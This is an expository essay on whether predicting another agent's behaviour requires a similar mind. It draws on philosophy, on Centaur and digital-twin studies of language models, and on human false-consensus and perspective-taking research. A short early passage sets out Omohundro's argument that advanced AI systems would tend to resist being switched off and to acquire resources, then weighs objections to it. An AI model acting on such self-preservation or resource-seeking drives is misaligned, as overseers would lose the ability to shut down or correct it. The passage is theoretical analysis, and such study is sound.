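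These correlations measure how well the model matched people, not how often people were right. The dots had no goals, only paths that the experimenters had drawn. The instructions described them as intelligent aliens, yet participants still expected them to take short cuts and stick to a purpose. That suggests people will apply the same assumptions to almost anything they regard as an agent, but it is little evidence of whether the assumptions would hold for real aliens. The model's fit also depended heavily on which goals the observer was assumed to consider possible. The version that allowed changes of goal matched people best in the first two experiments but did no better than the simple rule in the third.

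### What almost any agent would want

An observer who doesn't know a target's final goal might still predict some of its behaviour. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Being switched off would stop a system from paying bills or winning at chess, and more money or computing power would help it do either.

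Dennett had already credited naturally evolved creatures with desires for survival, wealth and power, which he derived from their biological needs, in a passage that Stich quotes. Omohundro's argument relies only on the relation between ends and means, so if it is sound, it should apply to minds in general, including those that never evolved. The observer doesn't need to resemble the target or want to survive herself to make the prediction.

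Predicting that a system will protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goals, requires assuming that those goals last and that it plans well enough to see what would serve them. A system that answers one question and then has nothing left to achieve gains little by staying switched on. Resources also take effort to acquire, and grabbing them may provoke opposition, so a weak agent may do better by obeying its owners. Designers could give a system a goal that conflicts with self-preservation, such as shutting down on request.

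The prediction is also vague. Someone who accepts it will expect the chatbot to prefer more money to less, other things being equal. To predict whether it will ask for a larger budget, move money between accounts or do nothing this month, she also has to know what it is trying to do, how far ahead it plans and what it thinks it can get away with.

### Which mistakes to expect

Real targets are not perfectly rational, so an observer who wants to predict them has to know how they fall short. Dennett admits that his method gives no clear answer about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. Stich thinks the problem is much more common. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy can't yet do sums well in his head, not that he wants to cheat him or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

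Stich argues that people readily accept some failures of reasoning and not others. He imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. Oscar's data implied danger, but nobody could have seen this without a theorem that wasn't proved until six months later. He also imagines Otto, who has memorised the rule that he must order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, does nothing, and says that it never occurred to him to order one. Both fall short of perfect rationality, but people would excuse Oscar and suspect Otto of hiding something, because they can't imagine themselves making Otto's mistake. On Stich's view, observers do imagine themselves in the target's position, at least to decide which errors are believable.

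Philosophers of language had met the same problem in interpreting speech. Donald Davidson argued for a principle of charity, under which anyone trying to understand a stranger's words has to assume that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed replacing it with a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected in a way as similar as possible to her own. In one of his examples, a party guest says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The guest can see a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a real martini in the garden, where the guest hasn't been. An interpreter following the principle of charity would have reason to take the remark to be about the man in the garden,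 since it would then be true. With the principle of humanity, she would more likely conclude that the guest means the man in view and has made an understandable mistake.

Grandy defended his principle as an aid to prediction. He argued that because nobody has a complete theory of human behaviour, people predict what someone will do by considering what they themselves would do with the relevant beliefs and desires. This was 13 years before Gordon and Heal published their first papers on simulation. On Grandy's account, predicting from beliefs and desires relies on a resemblance between the two minds, at least for human observers, although the method had seemed not to need one.

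Still, the observer needs to know the target's typical mistakes, and her own mind is only one source of that knowledge. A teacher with a pile of marked homework could predict the boy's subtraction errors better than most adults could by imagining themselves at his age. The people who misjudged what they would ask for a mug were predicting themselves, so they had the best possible model of the target, yet they still got its error wrong. Using oneself as a model matters most when there are no records of the target's past mistakes.

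Dennett suggested that natural selection should have given creatures on another planet mostly true beliefs and sound reasoning, so an observer who knew their goals could predict their behaviour. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will hold many false beliefs about food, but may live longer than a more careful reasoner. An observer who knew only that an alien had evolved would not know where to expect its errors.

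### The rational agent and its mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching a target, for however long, can't reveal both its goals and its typical mistakes without further assumptions. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function, *R*, assigns a number to how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation. All the agent's rationality and biases are in the planner. The observer sees the policy, π, and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

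Any reward function is compatible with a policy π, because one can always combine it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. In a less trivial case, a fully rational agent with reward function *R* always chooses the action that scores highest on *R*, while a fully anti-rational agent with reward function −*R* always chooses the action that scores lowest on −*R*. These are the same action, so the two agents behave identically in every situation, although they want opposite things. For example, a passenger who boards the 18:40 home may want to get home and plan well, or may want to stay in town and plan so badly that she always does what will get her home.

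Further observation can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both imply the same behaviour. They are also almost equally simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, because changing the first into the second takes little more than two minus signs. A preference for simpler descriptions therefore gives little reason to reject the second, though most people would call it absurd and expect simplicity to rule it out.

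Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description of an agent's goals may give the wrong answer. One very simple description is that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy. Another is that, at each moment, it wants only to do whatever it is about to do. A description that people would accept has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a description would be more complex, but they present this as a conjecture because nobody has written one down to measure. Their results on simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen description has the shortest program.

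To escape the result, an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what the target is likely to want or how well it plans. If she assumes that it is rational, she can rule out the anti-rational agent. She also has to restrict the possible goals to rule out the agent that only wants to do whatever it does, since that agent always gets exactly what it wants. The model by Baker and colleagues includes both kinds of assumption. Its agents usually choose good steps, and their goals are places in a maze. Dennett also restricts goals by starting from the assumption that everyone desires survival and comfort.

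Examining how the target makes decisions may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing as if his hand is better. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If her decisions came from a program, an observer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know what the program's variables stood for, which is hard to work out in a computer and much harder in a brain.

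People often agree about one another's motives, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a LessWrong post whose writer also worked on the proof, attributes these assumptions to an empathy module that is much the same in everyone. The same module leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market, and the writer expects that humans and aliens would misread each other however much information they had. A commenter disagreed, arguing that aliens who could already predict human behaviour might learn what "wants to take a walk" means from enough labelled examples, as a new factory worker learns what a colleague means by a word for a machine fault. The aliens could do this without having human motives, but humans would have to supply the labels, so the aliens would still be relying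 on human assumptions.

The proof limits how well an observer can infer goals much more than how well she can predict actions. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer perfect knowledge of the target's policy, so she can already predict everything the target does. Suppose the observer now thinks the passenger outside the station is as likely as not to be an anti-planner, who turns left with probability 0.1 if she wants a taxi and 0.8 if she wants a bus. After one left turn, the probability that the passenger wants a taxi is still 0.5, so the observer has learned nothing about her goal. But the probability that her next turn will be left has risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

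For someone who wants to help the passenger, this is a serious problem, because giving her what she wants and stopping her from getting it would look the same. Someone who only wants to predict where she will turn doesn't need to know what she wants, as long as she stays in situations they have already observed. But real observers see a target in only some situations and have to extrapolate to others. The theory that the passenger wants to get home helps predict what she will do at a station she has never visited, but the theory that she wants to do whatever she does predicts nothing. A contribution to the LessWrong discussion *Grokking the intentional stance* argues that if a description of a target's beliefs and desires is to hold in new kinds of situation, it should follow the real causes of the target's behaviour as closely as possible, which requires further assumptions about its cognitive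 architecture. An observer built like the target may make the right assumptions without noticing, while one with a different architecture would have to learn them.

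## Can a learned system unlike us predict human behaviour?

A system that isn't built like a person can still learn from records of what people have done. If predicting people required a shared cognitive architecture, no amount of this learning would make the system good at it. Large language models are a convenient test because they run on computer chips and haven't lived human lives, and researchers can compare their predictions with what people choose next.

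### Centaur

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on the results of 160 psychology experiments. Their data set, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, all written out in ordinary language. In one experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines and see how many points each choice wins. In others, they choose between lotteries or say whether a letter matches the one they saw two letters earlier.

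Binz and colleagues kept Llama's weights fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original total. They counted the loss only on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so the new weights adjusted to predict what people did and not the wording of the instructions. The training took about five days on a single chip.

Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. To predict each choice, it was given the instructions and everything that person had done so far. Models were scored by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44. Psychologists' models, each designed for a particular kind of task, averaged 0.56. Llama, the language model that was fine-tuned to make Centaur, nearly matched them before that training, with an average of 0.58. These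 scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Predicting new people's behaviour in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. One retold a familiar task about spaceships and treasure with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51, against 0.61 for a psychologists' model (lower is better). Another added a third option to a two-option slot-machine task, and the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. The experiment least like those in Psych-101 used logic problems based on a law school admission test, as Psych-101 included no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, so the typical probability assigned to a person's answer was about 19% for Centaur and 15% for Llama. Centaur therefore improved on a weak forecast,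 but there was no specialised model to compare it with.

Forecasting one choice at a time is easier than behaving like a person for a whole experiment, because the model sees each real choice before predicting the next. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play some of the experiments alone, building on its own earlier choices. In one slot-machine task, its average reward was 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In the spaceship task, some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded, and others combine the two, and Centaur's runs showed the same range of strategies.

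In a further test, Centaur replaced participants who had to predict how a player would act in economic games. It predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player with matched statistics 35% of the time. People had shown the same difference. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant Centaur had picked up something important about human cognition. The artificial player may have been hard for Centaur to predict, or Centaur may have imitated participants who found it hard. Either way, a system without a human brain reproduced a bias towards human targets that one might have attributed to having such a brain.

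### Shortcuts in the data

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, anyone who sees a participant press the same key five times in a row can guess the sixth press without knowing what the experiment is about. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when Xie and Zhu gave it no description of the task. In other tasks, it underperformed once they removed the participant's earlier choices.

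Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything but the sequence of key presses, it was still ahead on two. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it made some use of the text they had removed.

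The misleading order is weaker evidence than it seems. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict never received that order, and their recorded choices showed they weren't obeying it, so a sensible forecaster would have ignored it too. The bare key presses are harder to dismiss, because they leave almost nothing to understand. But predicting from someone's habits is still prediction, and people do it too when they expect a friend to take the 18:40 because she took it yesterday. Xie and Zhu's result is mainly a reason to expect less of Centaur when it has no record of a person's choices.

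Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme. Binz's team did not answer Live Science's questions about the criticism before publication, so their defence consists of the original tests.

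Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, objects that Centaur lacks human limits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven, and that they could prompt it to react in one millisecond. Psych-101 includes a digit-memory task, so Centaur had trained on records of people forgetting digits. It had apparently learned what people do in that task without acquiring the memory limit that causes their errors.

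*Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the human mind, but they don't support the claim that prediction requires shared cognitive architecture. If Centaur predicts what people do in experiments without sharing the limits of human memory, it is a better counterexample to that claim than a system that shared them would be.

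### Simulating named individuals

Centaur learns about a participant from the choices she has just made. Another approach is to give a language model a long description of a real person and ask it how she would answer questions she has not discussed. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to simulate each person.

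The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about subjects such as politics, religion and family. Park and colleagues withheld the answer to each question and removed questions that largely repeated the interview. The last column below scores each method on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 100% is the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

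| Method | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Claude, with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Claude, with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Results like these are often reported as a percentage of the participants' own accuracy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites a figure of 85% from the first version of Park's study. On this scale, Claude would score 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5), and always guessing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, would score 75%.

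An observer can sometimes predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them herself, so people's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on prediction accuracy. Suppose someone unsure about a question answers "agree" 80% of the time, at random, and "disagree" otherwise. She will match her own earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an observer who always predicts "agree" will be right 80% of the time.

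The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. If a participant mentions being enrolled in school, for example, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. This inference requires general knowledge of how people live, but the model doesn't have to imagine being a student. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random.

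### Averages and individuals

Peng and colleagues obtained much less impressive results with digital twins, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular person. They gave each twin that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies on topics such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and Peng and colleagues compared 164 of their responses with the twins'.

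They scored accuracy by distance, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person it modelled answered 5 got 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographic facts about the person averaged 0.746, and one given no information about the person averaged 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629. Compared with having no information, the twins' personal details reduced the error by only about 5%, from 0.266 to 0.252.

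The twins were a little better than the demographic version at telling people apart. Across participants, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they modelled, against 0.15 for the demographic version. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. If two passengers rate their annoyance at a missed train 2 and 4 out of 7, an observer who predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time. An observer who predicts 3 and 5 is just as far off, but has correctly worked out who is more annoyed. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

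A predictor can get a group's average right without capturing how its members differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes this point about models that estimate personality from people's writing. Their average error was often low because most people score near the middle of the scale and the models guessed close to it. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

The twins don't automatically get averages right either. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than those of the people they were modelled on, on 154 of the 164 measures. A railway company that used them to plan for stranded passengers might predict the typical reaction roughly correctly but underestimate how many people would do something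 unusual.

In Park's five experiments, the simulations that used interviews and surveys largely predicted the relative sizes of the effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and real sizes. But they typically exaggerated an effect about fivefold. A researcher who used these predictions to choose a sample size would recruit too few people to detect the real effect.

Some of the disagreement between Park and Peng probably comes from their different prediction tasks. Park used participants' survey answers to help predict other survey answers, whereas Peng tested twins on new studies covering a wide range of subjects. The two teams also used different models, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Centaur was a worse basis for twins than GPT-4.1, despite its extensive training on human choices.

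### Where the predictions fail

Language models tend to predict that people will be more sensible and better informed than they are. Peng's twins usually gave the right answer to factual questions that the people they were modelled on got wrong. They also failed to reproduce how adding a third product can change people's choice between the first two. When Peng and colleagues tested whether people stick with an option already selected for them, the twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version. They had probably learned the published result without learning when it applies.

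More information about the person doesn't necessarily fix this. In Park's economic games, players decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale where the largest possible error is 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, while assigning everyone the average choice had an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulations leaned towards the choices that earn the most money, and two-hour interviews about the participants' lives didn't correct this.

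Park and colleagues also trained a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' choices in these games. Its error fell to 0.24, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. That can beat guessing the average because the median is the single guess that minimises this kind of error. The model had learned what people usually do but little about which people choose differently.

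This weakness fits Newell and colleagues' view that architecture shows mainly in imperfect behaviour. If they are right, an observer with a different architecture should be worst at predicting human mistakes. But Centaur predicted many of people's less rational choices when it had records of similar ones, so the weakness may come from the data rather than the architecture. A human observer might not have done better either, since the people who priced mugs in the earlier experiment couldn't predict a bias they were about to show themselves.

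Accuracy also depends on who the target is. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits. Psych-101 has a related problem, since its participants come mostly from rich, Western, educated populations, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge. Some of these differences shrink with better information about each person. In Park's study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 percentage points with demographic facts alone to 5.2 with interviews and surveys. People's own consistency also varied by 5.2 points between these groups. For religious attendance, however, the accuracy gap grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

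### What the records replace

All these systems succeed only because they learned from vast human records, and the experiments show how much they depend on those records. After Park and colleagues trained Qwen on participants' survey answers, it reached 75.2% when given their interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% when given demographic facts. A defender of the necessity claim who cites this dependence still concedes the main point, because learning from human records explains how an observer can predict people without being built like them.

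One of Park's comparisons used a set of decision trees, a standard statistical method that sorts people through a series of simple questions. The trees reached 72.6% on the General Social Survey, almost exactly Claude's score. A defender might answer that learning from so many records makes a system's mind like ours. Whether or not it can, that answer is hard to extend to decision trees, which hardly anyone would claim share a human cognitive architecture. Unlike Claude, though, the trees needed other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The researchers would have to put a new question to hundreds of people before the trees could predict the answers, whereas Claude could draw on what it had already learned from human writing.

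Data can therefore substitute for resemblance, but gathering and learning from it takes resources. Centaur needed Llama's original training plus 10.7 million recorded choices. In Park's study, each person simulated received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. The observer needs more data when the target moves beyond the existing records. A passenger who has never seen a study of missed trains can still make a reasonable guess about another passenger by imagining herself on the platform.

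Park and Peng compared their simulations with simple rules, other models and the participants' own answers. Testing whether a similar observer has an advantage would also require human observers to read the same interviews and make predictions about the same people. Claude's 72.8% is strong evidence that a dissimilar observer can predict people, but without that comparison we can't tell whether a similar one would have done better.

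## Do people predict those who resemble them more accurately?

Any two people have much the same cognitive architecture, so experiments on people can't show how well an observer without it would predict them. They can show whether smaller similarities, such as shared tastes or a shared mood, help one person predict another. These could help because people tend to start from themselves when they predict others. Psychologists have measured how strongly people do this and how often it misleads them.

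### The false consensus effect

In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student decided in private and then estimated how many of the others would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33%.

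People think a choice is more common if they would make it themselves, a tendency Ross and colleagues called the false consensus effect. They may still think the choice is rare. Someone who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would, but probably gives a higher estimate than people who wouldn't do it.

The false consensus effect also appeared in questionnaire studies. In one, 320 students read stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use a filmed remark in a commercial. Students who said they would sign the release thought 76% of their peers would sign, and the rest thought 57% would. In another, 80 students described themselves on 34 items and estimated how many college students shared each trait. On 32 of the items, students who had the trait gave higher estimates than those who didn't. The difference was often small, and it was not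 significant for any everyday activity, such as watching television or playing tennis. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, cites a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

If two groups give different estimates of the same number, at least one is wrong, but the other may be right. In the sandwich-board study, 60% of the students agreed to wear the board. The estimate from those who agreed was off by only about two percentage points, while the estimate from those who refused was off by 27. Among students asked to wear a board reading "Eat at Joe's", 70% agreed, and those who agreed underestimated how many would, guessing 61%.

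Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the personalities of one person who had worn the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused to wear it drew stronger conclusions about the wearer, while those who had agreed drew slightly stronger ones about the refuser. People seem to attribute someone's behaviour to character mainly when they wouldn't have done the same.

### One's own choice as evidence

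In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that much of this may not be a mistake at all. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out his reasoning. Suppose a student has no idea how many people will wear the board, so she treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Her best estimate is 50%. Then she agrees to wear it. She is a member of the group, and a member is more likely to agree if 80% of them would than if 20% would. Bayes' rule tells her to weight each possible share by the chance it gave of what she has just observed, so 80% now gets four times the weight of 20%. For a large group, the new estimate is

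(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of people she has observed and *k* is the number who agreed. She has observed only herself, so *n* and *k* are both 1 and the estimate is two thirds. A student who refuses has a *k* of 0 and should estimate one third. Two students who reason perfectly should therefore disagree by 33 percentage points if each knows only their own choice. The Stanford students disagreed by 29, and their estimates of 62% and 33% were close to what the formula gives.

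The argument depends on the student knowing almost nothing beyond her own decision. If she has already seen 20 people agree, her decision should hardly change her estimate. The formula gives 22/23 if she agrees too and 21/23 if she refuses, a difference of about four percentage points.

Krueger and Clement tested this with 222 students, who read about the Stanford study and estimated what percentage of people had agreed to wear the board. They then asked the students to imagine meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20, and to estimate again each time. At first, the students who would have worn the board gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who wouldn't. After imagining 20 people who had all agreed, the two groups were still 15 points apart, at 67% and 52%. Both should have been above 90%.

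Another 97 students imagined drawing chips from an urn that held red and blue chips in unknown proportions. After one blue chip, three quarters of them still estimated that half the chips were blue, though the formula gives 67%. They treated one chip as almost no evidence, whereas the other students had treated their own choice as strong evidence. Krueger and Clement infer that people who project aren't doing Dawes's calculation, even when they reach the same answer. In a third experiment, 122 students estimated how many adults would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. Krueger and Clement warned some of them about the bias, showed others the true figure after each estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this reduced the bias significantly.

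Dawes's reply still matters for prediction because it separates two questions that the word "false" conflates. People may give their own choices too much weight as evidence, but a moderate amount of projection may still make their predictions more accurate.

### When more projection would have helped

Most people are in the majority on most questions, so projection will often give accurate predictions, as it did for the traveller who would have waited for the next train herself. How much it helps an observer depends on how typical she is of the people she is predicting.

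Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. He then calculated how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes. Among those predicting the average consumer's attitudes, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Across the three groups, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. Hoch found that people had trouble identifying other useful information about the target and using it consistently, so their own attitudes were often the best guide they had.

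This is the clearest evidence that resemblance helps a human observer. But fellow students and spouses are also more familiar to the observer than the average consumer is. She has met them, talked to them and had reasons to find out what they think.

### Couples after two years and after forty

*Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010), a study of couples in Germany, makes it possible to separate the effect of similarity from that of acquaintance. It included 38 couples in or near their twenties, who had been together for about two years, and 20 couples in their sixties and seventies, who had been together for about 41. Each person rated 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose slightly unusual items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people couldn't rely on remembering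 what their partner had said about them. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time.

| | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Items that both partners rated the same | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Correct where their ratings matched | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Correct where their ratings differed | 33.9% | 26.1% |

In the last two rows, both age groups did far better where partners had the same taste. This is not strong evidence for resemblance, because projection alone would produce that gap. Someone who always predicted her own rating would score 100% on the items where she and her partner matched and 0% on the rest. Her overall score would equal the figure in the second row, which makes that row a fairer comparison. The younger couples beat it by nearly eight points, and the older couples, after four decades together, beat it by about two.

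The older couples were no more alike than the younger ones, but they assumed more similarity when predicting each other's ratings. On items where the partners' ratings differed, older people gave their own rating as their prediction 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger people. Both groups thought they had got about 62% of their predictions right.

The older couples' lower accuracy suggests that decades of acquaintance don't guarantee good predictions, and that an observer who believes she resembles the target may stop looking for differences. It doesn't prove that long marriages make people worse at prediction, because the older couples also belonged to another generation and Scheibehenne and colleagues didn't follow any couple over time.

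In *Cognitive Empathy*, Spaulding argues that people tend to simulate those they see as belonging to their own group, whether or not they are alike in the ways that matter. The groups shift with context, so a runner may see other runners as her group in one conversation and people who share her politics as her group in the next. If the likeness is superficial, she will project values or knowledge that the other person lacks. Spaulding gives the example of Edward Snowden, who gave classified documents about American surveillance to journalists in 2013. Someone could share his nationality, profession and concern for privacy, and still mispredict him because they rank safety above privacy. Reasoning from general knowledge and facts about the person takes more effort than simulating them, but Spaulding considers it appropriate for any target.

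### Observers in a different state

An observer can also differ from the target in how she feels at the time. The economist George Loewenstein calls the resulting errors hot-cold empathy gaps. People who are calm, fed and rested underestimate how strongly fear, hunger or pain will affect someone's behaviour, including their own later behaviour. People who are afraid, hungry or in pain make the opposite mistake. Loewenstein and Leaf Van Boven asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Compared with people about to exercise, those who had just finished were more likely to say that thirst would trouble the hikers most.

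Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, describe two steps in predicting what someone in a different emotional situation will do. The observer first predicts what she would do in that situation, then adjusts for the ways she thinks the other person differs from her. In their two experiments, participants underestimated how much fear of embarrassment would affect other people. By this account, an observer can know the other person very well and still predict wrongly, because she starts from a mistaken prediction about herself. For example, someone sitting comfortably at home might imagine that she would sing at a friend's wedding, judge that her brother is a little shyer than she is, and conclude that he will probably sing too. She may be right about how shy he is compared with her, but wrong to think that she would sing.

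### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for avoiding egocentric errors is to imagine the other person's point of view. Schroeder's *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life* describes an experiment in which this would have helped. A participant and a director looked at a set of boxes from different sides, and the director couldn't see some of them. On some trials, the director asked the participant to move the smallest truck, but the smallest one the participant could see was hidden from the director. On these trials, 51% of children and 21% of adults reached for the wrong truck.

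Most people expect that trying to take another person's perspective helps them understand that person. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described experiments on understanding other people to 336 volunteers. They asked whether participants who tried to put themselves in the other person's shoes would be more accurate than those who got no instructions, or less. About 68% expected the perspective-takers to be more accurate, and the rest split almost evenly between the group without instructions and no difference.

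In their first 15 experiments, Eyal and colleagues used standard tests with strangers as targets. Participants looked at faces, postures or pairs of eyes and named the emotion, decided whether smiles were genuine, or watched people answer questions and judged whether they were lying. The researchers told some of the roughly 1,100 participants to take the target's perspective as if they were that person, and gave the rest no special instructions. Those told to take the target's perspective said they had tried harder to do so, but they were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The loss was inconsistent across experiments, and one test of fake smiles produced a loss in one experiment and a gain in another. The 15 experiments fairly firmly rule out the improvement that most people expected.

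The next nine experiments had people who knew something about each other, including friends and spouses, predict attitudes and preferences. Imagining the other person's perspective again brought no consistent benefit. Eyal and colleagues didn't find a method that worked until the final experiment, when they let people talk to the person whose views they had to predict. Imagining that person's perspective still didn't help. A later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, also recommends asking as the most widely effective method, and adds that people seem largely unable to tell whether their method is a good one.

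Eyal and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing reduced egocentrism from improved accuracy. The perspective-taking instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, but they replaced it with something no more reliable. Giving up one's own view removes an error when observer and target disagree, but it removes a correct answer when they agree, which is why the spouses in Hoch's study would have gained from projecting more. Earlier studies often did not show this because they used pairs known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers.

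These experiments suggest that an observer who shares the target's architecture still needs facts about the target, and that imagination doesn't supply them. They don't show that simulation is useless, though. People without instructions may have been simulating anyway, in which case the experiments tested only whether deliberate extra effort adds anything. Naming an emotion from a photograph also involves much less pretending than predicting what a friend will do after missing a train.

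### Autistic and non-autistic people

Research on autism comes closest to testing this question in people whose minds work differently. Psychologists have long described autistic people as having trouble working out what others think. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people also misread autistic people, but that few regard this as a deficit because non-autistic people are the majority. He called this mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem. If he is right, members of each group should understand one another better than they understand members of the other group.

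In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested part of this idea by having 72 adults pass a story along nine chains of eight people. The first person in each chain heard the story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved as many details as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details faster.

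Crompton and colleagues did not replicate the main result in a larger study of 311 people, published in 2025. Mixed chains passed on the story about as well as chains of a single kind. The larger study deserves more weight because the first had only three chains of each kind, and any details one person forgets early in a chain are lost to everyone after them. Autistic chains again did as well as non-autistic ones, which counts against the view that autistic people are generally poor at passing on information. But the larger study does not support the idea that either group passes on information better among its own members.

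Milton could still be right about understanding, since the game measured how accurately people repeated a story. A person can repeat a story accurately without being able to predict what the person who told it will do next. Many people can also predict a relative's behaviour very well but remember little of what he says.

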